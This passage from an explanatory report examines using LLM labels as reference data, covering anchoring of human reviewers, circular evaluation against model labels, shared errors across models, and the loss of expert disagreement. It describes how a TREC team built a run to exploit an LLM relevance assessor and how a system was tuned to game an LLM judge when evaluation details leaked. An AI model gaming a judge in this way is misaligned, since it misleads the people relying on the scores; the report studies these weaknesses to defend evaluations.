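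If reviewers behaved like this on 1,000 model labels, 100 of them wrong, they would catch 50 of the errors but also reject about 150 correct labels. Around 6 percent of the approved labels would still be wrong, down from 10 percent before the review. The real rates could be quite different, because Choudhury and colleagues ran a pilot study with participants whose credentials were unverified, made about half of the recommendations wrong, and told participants after each case whether the advice had been correct. Reviewers who rarely see errors and never learn which ones they missed may be less alert.

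Some experts hardly ever follow suggestions. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) tested 223 dermatologists in 2023 on images of skin lesions. The dermatologists gave an answer, saw advice from an AI image classifier, and could then revise their answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used the same sequence with 46 dermatology physicians, who answered written questions and then saw an LLM's answer with its sources. Both studies measured how often doctors who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often doctors who were right kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

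| Study | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Küper | 10% | 86% |
| Chanda and colleagues, all answers | 64% | 65% |
| Chanda and colleagues, doctor judged that a source supported the LLM | 77% | 35% |
| Chanda and colleagues, doctor judged that no source did | 34% | 92% |

The 86 percent in Küper's study is less reassuring than it looks, because a doctor who ignored all advice would score 100 percent. The dermatologists rarely changed their minds in either direction, and seeing the AI's advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. More experienced dermatologists relied on the advice less. If the manufacturer's engineers behaved this way, their approved ratings would be nearly independent of the model, but reviewing its suggestions would correct few of their own mistakes.

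The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were more open to advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When the LLM was wrong, doctors abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought one of its sources supported it, but in only 2 of 25 where they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so doctors who already found the LLM's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

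*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a large trial in which AI assistance led to a loss of accuracy in only 0.6 percent of observations, and pathologists clearly adopted an AI error in 0.2 percent. These low rates can be consistent with the more worrying results, because they count all observations, including the many in which the AI gave no wrong advice to follow. They show that an accurate model does little harm overall, but not how often a pathologist catches a mistake, which a company needs to know if it relies on reviewers as its safeguard.

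### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Hiding the model's label until the reviewer has given an answer is the most obvious remedy for anchoring, but it does not always work. The doctors in both dermatology studies answered first, and many in Chanda and colleagues' study still gave up correct answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar effect in people who interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right but fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

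Answering before seeing the model's suggestion therefore does not make a reviewer's final answer independent of it. The main advantage of answering first is that it gives the company a record of the reviewer's own judgment, provided the first answer is stored separately and not overwritten. The *WhoSaidIt* project showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own, so it could compare the two. An approval screen records only the final label, so nobody can later work out what the reviewer would have said alone.

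Recording a reviewer's answer before they see the model's suggestion also preserves their original level of confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw an AI's output. Some kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it, most commonly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. If the database held only their final confidence, that confidence would look like independent support for the rating.

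Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. Seventy US physicians worked through difficult written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent alone and 82 percent after revising. The difference in final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Seeing the AI's analysis first did lead to better scores on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was good at these cases and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show which order better protects against a wrong suggestion.

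The trial also found anchoring in the opposite direction, from physician to AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the AI was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A company that wants two independent labels has to hide the expert's answer from the model as well.

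Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggests that experts first write down what a good answer must contain, and that the LLM then only check which of many answers contain it. Dietz built a prototype to prevent the "Rubber-Stamp Effect", her term for hurried reviewers believing the AI instead of checking it, but does not report testing whether the prototype works.

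### Showing alternatives

Another approach is to present arguments for several labels instead of recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose which legal provision each post violated. One group saw a single highlighted provision with a short explanation, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a control group had no AI. Each person with AI received correct assistance on one illegal post and incorrect assistance on another.

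| | One suggestion | Arguments for several options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as choosing a closely related provision, which is the kind of error that matters most in judgment calls. The arguments' small disadvantage when the AI was right could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the arguments would improve overall results if the AI were wrong in more than about one case in seven.

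Sekwenz and colleagues tested ordinary users, so professional moderators, who know their rules well, might gain less. The arguments also did not improve the reasons participants wrote for their reports.

### Showing evidence or confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowd workers to decide whether sentences written by an AI were accurate, and compared nine forms of assistance with none. They concentrated on the 280 sentences about which their fact-checking model was least confident. The model was right on 60.5 percent of these, and people working alone were right on 69.3 percent.

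Showing people the model's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of assistance that clearly improved overall accuracy, which rose to 73.3 percent. When the model's verdict was right, people with this evidence were correct 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the verdict and reasoning helped more when the model was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. This fits the results of Chanda and colleagues, who showed doctors sources together with an answer.

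People who saw the model's verdict with a confidence score still relied on it too much, even though the scores were fairly accurate and every sentence in this set had a low score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, also found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

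Confidence was more useful for deciding who should label a case. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise used a majority vote of people. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7 percent for the model alone to 89.3 percent, or to 91.3 percent when the people saw the evidence. The drawback is that nobody checks the cases where the model is confident but wrong.

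When the researchers returned to the same pool of workers, who had become better at the task, showing evidence no longer raised accuracy, though dividing the cases by confidence still did. Showing workers the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A company that tests its review screen on new staff should test it again once they have had some practice.

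## Why evaluation against model labels becomes circular

Evaluation is circular when it scores a system against labels that the same system, or one like it, produced or influenced. When a company uses a model's labels as the reference, it scores every later system by how often that system agrees with the model. The harm would be limited if the model and the later systems made unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes tend to coincide because developers often build those systems on the same model or a similar one, or train them on its labels.

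### How a worse system gets a better score

Suppose the manufacturer's LLM rated 90 percent of the 10,000 fault reports correctly by some independent standard, and its ratings are now the reference labels. The company wants to know which of two new systems is better at telling high-severity faults from low-severity ones.

With only two possible ratings, a system agrees with the reference when both are right and also when both are wrong. Let a be the system's accuracy and r the reference's. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share ar of the reports and both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − r), so:

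agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

System B is 97 percent accurate, and its errors are independent of the reference's, so its agreement with the reference is 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.876. System A is 85 percent accurate, but it repeats all 1,000 of the reference's errors and makes 500 more of its own. It disagrees with the reference only on those 500, so its agreement is 0.95.

| System | Accuracy | Errors shared with the reference | Agreement with the reference |
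|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 1,000 | 95.0% |
| B | 97% | 30 | 87.6% |
| A perfect system | 100% | 0 | 90.0% |
| A copy of the reference | 90% | 1,000 | 100% |

The company would choose system A, which makes five times as many mistakes as B. It would even prefer A to a perfect system, because a perfect system loses a point every time the reference is wrong.

System A's errors are not independent, so its score needs a more general formula. If s is the share of reports on which the system and the reference are both wrong, then:

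agreement = a + r − 1 + 2s

An extra percentage point of shared errors therefore raises the score as much as two extra points of accuracy. System A scores higher than B once it repeats more than 630 of the reference's 1,000 errors.

An inaccurate reference alone would not reverse the order. If A's errors, like B's, were independent of the reference's, A would score 0.78, well below B. With independent errors, each extra point of accuracy raises agreement by 2r − 1 points, or 0.8 here, so the more accurate system scores higher whenever the reference is right more than half the time.

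Agreement also cannot exceed r if the errors are independent. If the company knew its reference was 90 percent accurate, A's score of 95 percent would therefore be a clear sign of shared errors. But a company that treats the labels as correct has no estimate of r and will read 95 percent as an excellent result.

### The labeling model as a ceiling

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes a similar argument about search. Search metrics give a perfect score to any list that ranks every document labeled relevant above the rest, so a list copied from the labels scores perfectly and no other list can score higher. If a better system finds a relevant document that the labels missed, it loses points.

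In 2001, Soboroff saw an extreme case of this in an experiment that replaced TREC's human labels with random choices from the documents that the competing systems had found. The best systems then appeared to be among the worst. The random labels favored documents that many systems had found, so they penalized systems for finding documents that the others had missed.

Human labels also put a ceiling on the performance an evaluation can measure. If a second assessor's choices were scored as a search system's output, they would get less than a perfect score because people disagree about relevance. Soboroff accepts this ceiling because search systems are supposed to serve people. With model labels, the ceiling is the model's performance, and the systems being evaluated probably contain the same model. Soboroff adds that if we really believed a model was a good assessor, "we would just use it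 as the system".

Soboroff slightly overstates the argument by predicting that each new and better model will score below the old one. This is certain only if the old model produced the labels, because it then agrees with itself. For other systems, the ceiling limits scores but may not change their order. In the two-class case, the highest possible agreement is 1 minus the difference between a and r, so system B cannot score above 0.93. Whether B scores below a worse system depends on how many of the reference's errors each of them shares.

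Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, observed the ceiling in real data. They had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and scored the other models as if its answers were correct. For each judge, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

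Soboroff allows an exception when the labeling model has relevant information that the evaluated systems lack. For example, the manufacturer could give its LLM the repair record, written after a mechanic opened the machine, and use the resulting ratings to score systems that see only the technician's first report. The LLM might still misread the record, but the record could correct a mistake the LLM would otherwise share with those systems.

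### The dispute over TREC 2024

TREC's 2024 evaluation prompted a dispute about whether these problems are serious in practice. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) compared human labels with GPT-4o labels from UMBRELA, their public reproduction of Bing's labeling method. Nineteen teams had submitted 77 runs, each containing one system's ranked results for every query. NIST's assessors labeled results for 27 queries without seeing any model output, and UMBRELA labeled the same results.

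The researchers ranked the runs by each set of labels and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. On their main measure, tau was 0.89, which means the rankings put only about one pair in eighteen in opposite orders. Upadhyay and colleagues, who include Soboroff, concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for ranking systems.

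The labels agreed much less on individual queries, where tau averaged 0.55. Many of the differences evidently canceled out when the researchers averaged each run's scores over the 27 queries. UMBRELA was also more lenient than people. Of about 332 results per query, it labeled an average of 108 irrelevant, compared with 172 for people. This leniency does not affect the ranking if it helps every system equally.

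The assessors made questionable decisions too. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one assessor gave the top rating to a document about people of Eastern European heritage. UMBRELA labeled the document irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with that label. They did not have the budget for a second set of human labels on the same queries, so their study cannot show how closely two groups of people would have agreed.

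Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the results and rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that a high overall tau partly reflects easy comparisons between strong and weak systems. Developers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, which means that about one pair of systems in four changed order depending on whether humans or the model did the labeling.

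Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit the automatic assessor. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the documents in the resulting order. This run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. Its grading prompt came from an earlier study, not UMBRELA, so the team needed only a rough imitation of the assessor to exploit it.

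In another of the team's runs, a model reordered the results of a standard baseline system. This moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place by people's labels and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. Adding a model judge can therefore be a real improvement, so honest developers have good reason to do it.

To see what would happen if everyone ranked results by UMBRELA's labels, Clarke and Dietz reordered every run that way. They then scored the reordered runs with the same labels and again with human labels.

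| Systems compared | Tau for the original runs | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 5 reordered systems, tau was −0.40, so the two sets of labels put seven of the ten pairs in opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, where 1 is perfect, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

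The inflated scores are the strongest part of this evidence because the gap is so large. The changes in ranking are less certain because only 27 queries had full human labels, there were no error bars, and systems whose human scores differ by a few hundredths could easily swap ranks by chance. Reordering all the runs by the same labels also makes them more alike, which would probably lower tau even if two groups of people had supplied the labels. The simulation is also a worst case, since every system received the exact labels later used to score it.

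Other studies also suggest that model labels are less reliable than a high tau implies. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) used five earlier years of TREC data to test whether GPT-4's labels and people's labels identified the same significant differences between systems. With equal numbers of queries and the more favorable of two measures, GPT-4's labels detected 83 to 94 percent of the significant differences found with people's labels. But they also showed a significant difference for 36 to 67 percent of the pairs of systems where people's labels showed none. GPT-4 and the assessors had labeled different queries, so two sets of human labels would have produced some of these mismatches too.

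In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that LLM judges (models used to score other systems) significantly favored search systems that used LLMs to rank results. They did not find the bias against AI-generated text that some earlier research had reported.

### Whether a different model helps

A company could try to avoid circularity by labeling its data with one developer's model and building its system on another's. This works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

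Kim and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer. When two of the 71 models were both wrong on a question with three incorrect options, they chose the same one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

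Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models matched the trusted labels 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they fall on the same cases. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These models shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

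To apply the agreement formula to these figures, suppose one such model labels the fault reports and another is the system being tested. Each is 92 percent accurate, and their errors correlate at 0.56. Both would be wrong on about 4.8 percent of the reports, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent. Measured against the first model's labels, the tested model would score 93.5 percent and a perfect system would score 92 percent.

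Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted labels, since good models will all be marked wrong when a label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the labels, which barely changed the error correlation among ten weaker models. The result is less reassuring for the leading models, which disagreed with only about 8 percent of the labels, so even a few wrong labels could explain much of the overlap in their errors.

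Using a panel of models doesn't solve the problem either. If n judges have an average error correlation ρ, their votes provide about as much independent information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) judges. The ten weaker models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were worth 1.4. (These numbers describe how much evidence the votes provide, not how accurate a majority vote will be.)

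Leading models shared few errors with weaker ones, so combining them gave more independent information. But the majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven was 91.5 percent accurate, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies. The weaker models made different errors partly because they made many more errors.

A judge that works differently from an LLM may also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took its 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets and checked how three LLM judges had rated those items. The LLMs gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. For a second classifier, from Perplexity, the figures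 were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

Many of these items were judgment calls. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Some of Jev's answers may have been reasonable readings that most raters didn't share. But on all seven datasets, the LLMs and classifiers agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

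### Preference for related models

A model judging text may also favor text like its own. This self-preference varies a lot. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small Gemma model overrated its own answers to health questions by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The bias was smaller on criteria that were easier to verify.

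Self-preference is easy to confuse with a correct judgment that a model's own answers are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoided this confusion by having different models judge the same answers. They used four families of open models, and no model judged its own output. A Qwen judge gave answers from the Qwen family 62.0 percent of the available support, while judges from the other three families gave them 54.4 percent. Judges from all four families favored answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

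Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading, because it made Qwen look heavily biased when Qwen's answers were the strongest, and Yi look unbiased when Yi's were the weakest. In a smaller sample, Awuni and colleagues also accounted for which answer people preferred, and the family effect did not shrink.

Training can create a similar preference between models that appear unrelated. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on text from GPT-4o and another on text from Gemini 1.5. They then had judges compare the two copies' answers, and measured how far a copy's win rate with a related judge exceeded its average win rate with both judges.

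| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training text | Excess win rate |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

If a copy's average win rate was 50 percent, an excess of 23.6 percent would mean that it won about 62 percent of comparisons scored by its related judge and 38 percent of those scored by the other. The effect grew with the share of model-written text in the training data and did not clearly disappear below any level. It was also stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics. However, the researchers found almost no effect when they paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead of Gemini.

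The judges could not reliably recognize answers from models trained on their own text, so asking a judge to identify the author would not reveal the problem. Buyers often can't find out either, since developers rarely publish their training data. The manufacturer might buy a fault-rating tool from another company without knowing that its developer had trained it on output from the same LLM that produced the reference labels.

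Choosing a judge from a different company can therefore reduce self-preference and the effects of shared training text, but it does much less to reduce the errors that capable models have in common.

### When systems and people adapt to the labels

If the manufacturer's developers spend a year tuning system B to match the reference labels, its agreement with them rises from 87.6 percent toward 100 percent, while its accuracy falls from 97 percent toward 90 percent, because a system can match all the labels only by copying the 1,000 wrong ones. The same tuning would improve a system that started at 80 percent accuracy. Agreement would rise for both systems, so the developers could not tell from it which one was becoming more accurate.

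In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes how a whole field can drift in this way without anyone cheating, through a "co-adaptation spiral." Researchers first compare an LLM judge with people on existing systems, most of which do not contain such a judge, and find good agreement. Developers then add similar judges to their systems, for example to reorder results or filter training data, because this also improves the results for people. The new systems now share the judge's errors, so the earlier comparison no longer shows that the judge can score them reliably. Companies that still trust the judge may adopt worse systems.

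Dietz bases this argument on earlier experiments, such as the TREC simulation, and does not measure how far the spiral has gone. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) test an extreme case. They altered a question-answering system to produce answers that an LLM judge would score highly. The system could reach near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the wording of the judge's prompt or the list of facts that a good answer should contain, had leaked or were predictable. Keeping an evaluation secret therefore offers little protection if a model can predict its contents.

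Dietz also doubts that using several LLM judges, hiding their labels or varying their prompts will protect an evaluation for long, since developers can build the same techniques into their systems. Developers can't build in a person's fresh judgment of a new case, but they can train on human labels once these are published, so evaluators need to keep collecting new ones.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns of a loop in which a judge's labels train a system and the system's output then trains the next judge. It recommends testing each generation against a fixed set of human labels. A steady fall in agreement would suggest that the models were drifting away from human judgment.

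People can also adapt to how they are scored. If the manufacturer scores its engineers against the LLM's ratings, an engineer as good as system B will get 87.6 percent, while a colleague who copies the LLM will get 100 percent. Engineers who care about their scores will learn to follow the LLM, and their ratings will then be much less useful for finding its errors. Similarly, GPT-4's F1 rose when its suggestions had influenced the reference labels. Medical researchers call a related problem incorporation bias, which occurs when a test's result helps determine the diagnosis used to evaluate the test.

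### When model labels still rank systems correctly

Model labels can still be useful for comparing systems. By the general agreement formula, the more accurate system gets the higher score if its lead in accuracy is more than twice the other system's lead in shared errors. System B leads A by 12 percentage points in accuracy, but A leads B by 9.7 points in shared errors, so B would need an accuracy lead of more than 19.4 points to score higher.

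Large differences in quality are therefore safer to measure than small ones. Model labels are also more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a system that probably share about the same number of errors with the reference, such as versions that differ only in how they handle spelling. The riskiest comparison is between an existing system and a version that adds the labeling model, because the new version then shares more errors with the labels.

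The TREC results are consistent with this. Tau was 0.84 among the top 60 original runs, few of which contained LLM judges. Upadhyay and colleagues also found that tau rose with more queries, from an average of 0.77 on random thirds of the 27 queries to 0.89 on all of them. But averaging over more queries does not remove a bias toward systems that resemble the judge.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues describe a relatively safe use of LLMs at Canva, a design software company. An LLM generated a document for a user to look for, some similar and dissimilar documents, and queries the user might type to find the right one. The correct result was therefore known in advance, and no model had to judge relevance afterward. The search system contained no LLM. Canva used these tests to reject bad changes early, then tested the remaining ones on real users.

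Dietz gives four conditions for using LLM judges in general. The judge should be independent of the systems it scores, and it should answer narrow questions that people can inspect instead of giving one overall verdict. The evaluation should include human-made material that a model cannot guess, and people should keep checking the judge on current systems. Agreement scores alone are not enough for the manufacturer to verify that the judge is independent. The manufacturer has to find out which reference labels are wrong to estimate how many of those errors a system shares.

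## What is lost when experts stop recording disagreement

When one engineer disagrees with the others about a fault report, the company has a reason to check the label. It loses that reason if an LLM labels every report and no engineers do.

Experts often disagree. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used for their replacement test, four experts judged how well LLMs supported queer youth and agreed with one another 69 percent of the time. In another, three experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations and agreed 66 percent of the time. Crowd workers who judged the sentiment of restaurant reviews agreed 86 percent of the time. Some questions are harder than others, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were unqualified.

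### What a dissenting rating can mean

Dissent is a recorded expert judgment that differs from the majority or from the model. Suppose four of the manufacturer's engineers rate a report "low" and one rates it "high". The company can learn more about why they disagree by having all five rate the report again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier ratings, and then discuss it.

| Reason for the dissent | Example | What usually happens on a second rating and in discussion |
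|---|---|---|
| The case is ambiguous | The technician wrote "some fluid under the pump" but not how much | Some engineers change their rating, and the group still differs after talking |
| The rule is unclear | The manual calls a leak severe if it is "near" electrical parts | The engineers repeat their ratings and split the same way on similar reports |
| A specialist noticed something | One engineer recognizes the described noise as a failing bearing | The dissenter repeats the rating, and the others switch once they hear why |
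| The kind of case is new | A new seal fails in a way the manual does not cover | Similar dissents appear on other reports about the same seal |
| Someone was careless | An engineer read "60 degrees" as "90 degrees" | The dissenter joins the majority and recognizes the mistake |

Only the last row describes an error that the company would want to delete. For the other four, the company would need to ask the technician for more detail, rewrite the manual, change the label, or add a new category.

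A second rating also helps to show how much of the disagreement is careless. Suppose two engineers disagree on 20 percent of reports, and each contradicts their own earlier rating on 8 percent. If the 8 percent are random slips, call that share s, and let D be the share of reports on which the engineers' settled opinions differ. Then:

observed disagreement = D(1 − s) + (1 − D)s

With these numbers, D is about 0.14, meaning the two engineers would still disagree on about 14 percent of reports if neither made any slips. The true share of informative disagreement may be higher, because engineers also change their minds about borderline reports, and the formula counts those changes as slips. The engineers must give both ratings without seeing the LLM's label, since suggestions make people agree more.

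Resolving a disagreement between experts can reveal the reason for it, but that reason is lost unless someone writes it down. The education researchers Thomas and colleagues criticize studies that report that raters discussed disagreements until kappa reached a target, but don't explain how the raters resolved them. If one teacher calls a tutor's hint good support and another says it gives away the answer, forcing them to agree removes a real difference of opinion from the data.

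Some disagreements come from the recording method. Thomas and colleagues show a tutoring transcript in which two coders marked a student's errors at slightly different moments, because an error message appeared on the screen before anyone mentioned it. In classroom videos, similar small timing differences produced low kappa values even though raw agreement was often above 90 percent.

### What a single label does to a classifier

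Suppose five engineers rate two reports. Three of them rate the first report "low", and all five rate the second "low". The LLM rates both "low", so the two reports look identical in a database that stores only the LLM's labels.

This matters if the company uses the labels to train a classifier that gives each new report a probability of being high severity. The usual training method adjusts the classifier to minimize this quantity:

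loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the classifier's probability of "high", and q is the share of "high" labels among reports that the classifier cannot tell apart. The loss is smallest when p equals q, so the classifier learns to repeat the share it finds in the labels. With a thousand reports like each of the two, it would learn the following:

| | Split report | Unanimous report |
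|---|---|---|
| Engineers' ratings | 3 low, 2 high | 5 low |
| LLM's label | Low | Low |
| Probability of "high" learned from the engineers | 40% | 0% |
| Probability of "high" learned from the LLM | About 0% | About 0% |

The missing 40 percent can change what the company does. Suppose a second look by a senior engineer costs $50 and always gives the right rating, while treating a severe fault as minor costs $1,000. A second look is then worthwhile when the probability of a severe fault exceeds 50/1,000, or 5 percent. Skipping it on a split report, as the classifier trained on the LLM's labels always would, costs $400 on average if the engineers' votes are a fair estimate of that probability.

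Lowering the threshold would not help much, because this classifier gives nearly the same probability to reports that split the experts and reports they agreed on. Testing it on more of the LLM's labels wouldn't reveal the problem. The LLM would label almost no reports "high", just as the classifier predicts, so the classifier's confidence would look accurate.

A company does not need five ratings per report to keep this information. If it sends each of the thousand split reports to one engineer chosen at random, the engineers will rate about 400 of them "high", and a classifier can still learn the 40 percent rate. A company that collects only one human rating per report can therefore still lose the spread by replacing that rating with a model label. A majority vote among the engineers also removes the spread, so some companies had already lost it before they used an LLM.

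One split vote is weak evidence of how much engineers disagree. When two of five engineers say "high", the share of all comparable engineers who would say so could be anywhere from about 12 to 77 percent. The spread of votes becomes informative over many similar reports.

### Whether LLMs reproduce the spread of human ratings

The manufacturer might try to recover the spread by having the LLM rate each report many times. LLMs generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different ratings. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency in LLM judges across several text-generation tasks.

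A model's inconsistency is closer to one engineer rating the same report differently on different days than to disagreement among experts, who differ because they have different training and have seen different machines. The model's ratings also have to vary on the reports that experts disagree about. An LLM that answered "high" at random 20 percent of the time would match the average of the two reports above, but its ratings would understate the doubt about the split report and overstate it for the unanimous one.

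Better reasoning does not necessarily help models predict disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared models with different kinds of reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct, became worse at predicting disagreement. Models trained on human feedback became better at it when asked to reason step by step. Ni and colleagues warn against replacing annotators with reasoning models where disagreement matters. A plausible explanation is that practice on questions with one right answer teaches a model to settle on one answer, which is useful in mathematics but not for predicting how five engineers will split.

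*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about emotions. A high score for matching the most common human label therefore does not show that a model can identify which cases people find difficult.

Another option is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a safety engineer. The Bing researchers found that asking GPT-4 to simulate several judges lowered its agreement with a trained assessor. They compared the result with one human label per document, so their test does not show whether the simulated judges disagreed where real ones would. Personas may produce more varied answers, but the manufacturer would have to collect ratings from its safety engineers to find out whether those answers resemble theirs. A persona also can't report a noise that only an experienced mechanic would recognize, unless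 the model has learned to recognize it from text.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains models to reproduce how individual annotators explain their labels. Such a model could preserve more of the variation than a generic persona, but training it requires a record of what each annotator decided.

### Choosing a judge when several ratings are defensible

Researchers were looking for ways to use disagreement before LLM judges became common. Perspectivist labeling keeps each annotator's label for training and evaluation, based on the view that many tasks have no single right answer. Jury learning uses those labels to train a model that predicts how each annotator would label a new case. The user then explicitly chooses whose predicted votes count, for example three maintenance engineers and three safety engineers, instead of relying on whoever happened to do the labeling.

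Both approaches deal with differences between people, but one person may also find several ratings reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine the effects of forced choice, where such a person must pick only one rating. They propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every rating the person considers reasonable.

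To see the difference, suppose ten engineers rate two more reports, about a valve and a motor:

| | Valve | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Only "low" is reasonable | 6 engineers | 0 |
| Only "high" is reasonable | 4 engineers | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 10 engineers |
| Forced choice | 6 low, 4 high | 6 low, 4 high |
| Share who consider "high" reasonable | 40% | 100% |

The engineers' forced choices are the same for the valve and the motor, although they have firm, opposing views about the valve and are all undecided about the motor. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices alone unless the instructions fully specify what to do in cases of doubt. Instructions can do this by adding a "maybe" option and telling people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

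Where that is impractical, they recommend choosing a judge in three steps:

1. Several people and each candidate LLM mark every rating they consider reasonable for each case. In the experiments, the researchers asked each LLM ten times.
2. For each rating, the evaluator calculates the share of people who included it and the share of the LLM's answers that included it.
3. The evaluator squares the difference between the two shares, adds up the squares for each case, and averages the totals over all cases. The LLM with the lowest average is the best judge.

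For example, if all the people and all the LLM's answers include "low", but 40 percent of the people include "high" and only 10 percent of the LLM's answers do, the error for that case is (0.4 − 0.1)², or 0.09.

The organization using the judge can then decide how to handle doubtful cases. One platform might remove a post if at least 30 percent of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, while another might wait for 70 percent. With forced choices, each rater makes that decision privately, and raters may decide differently.

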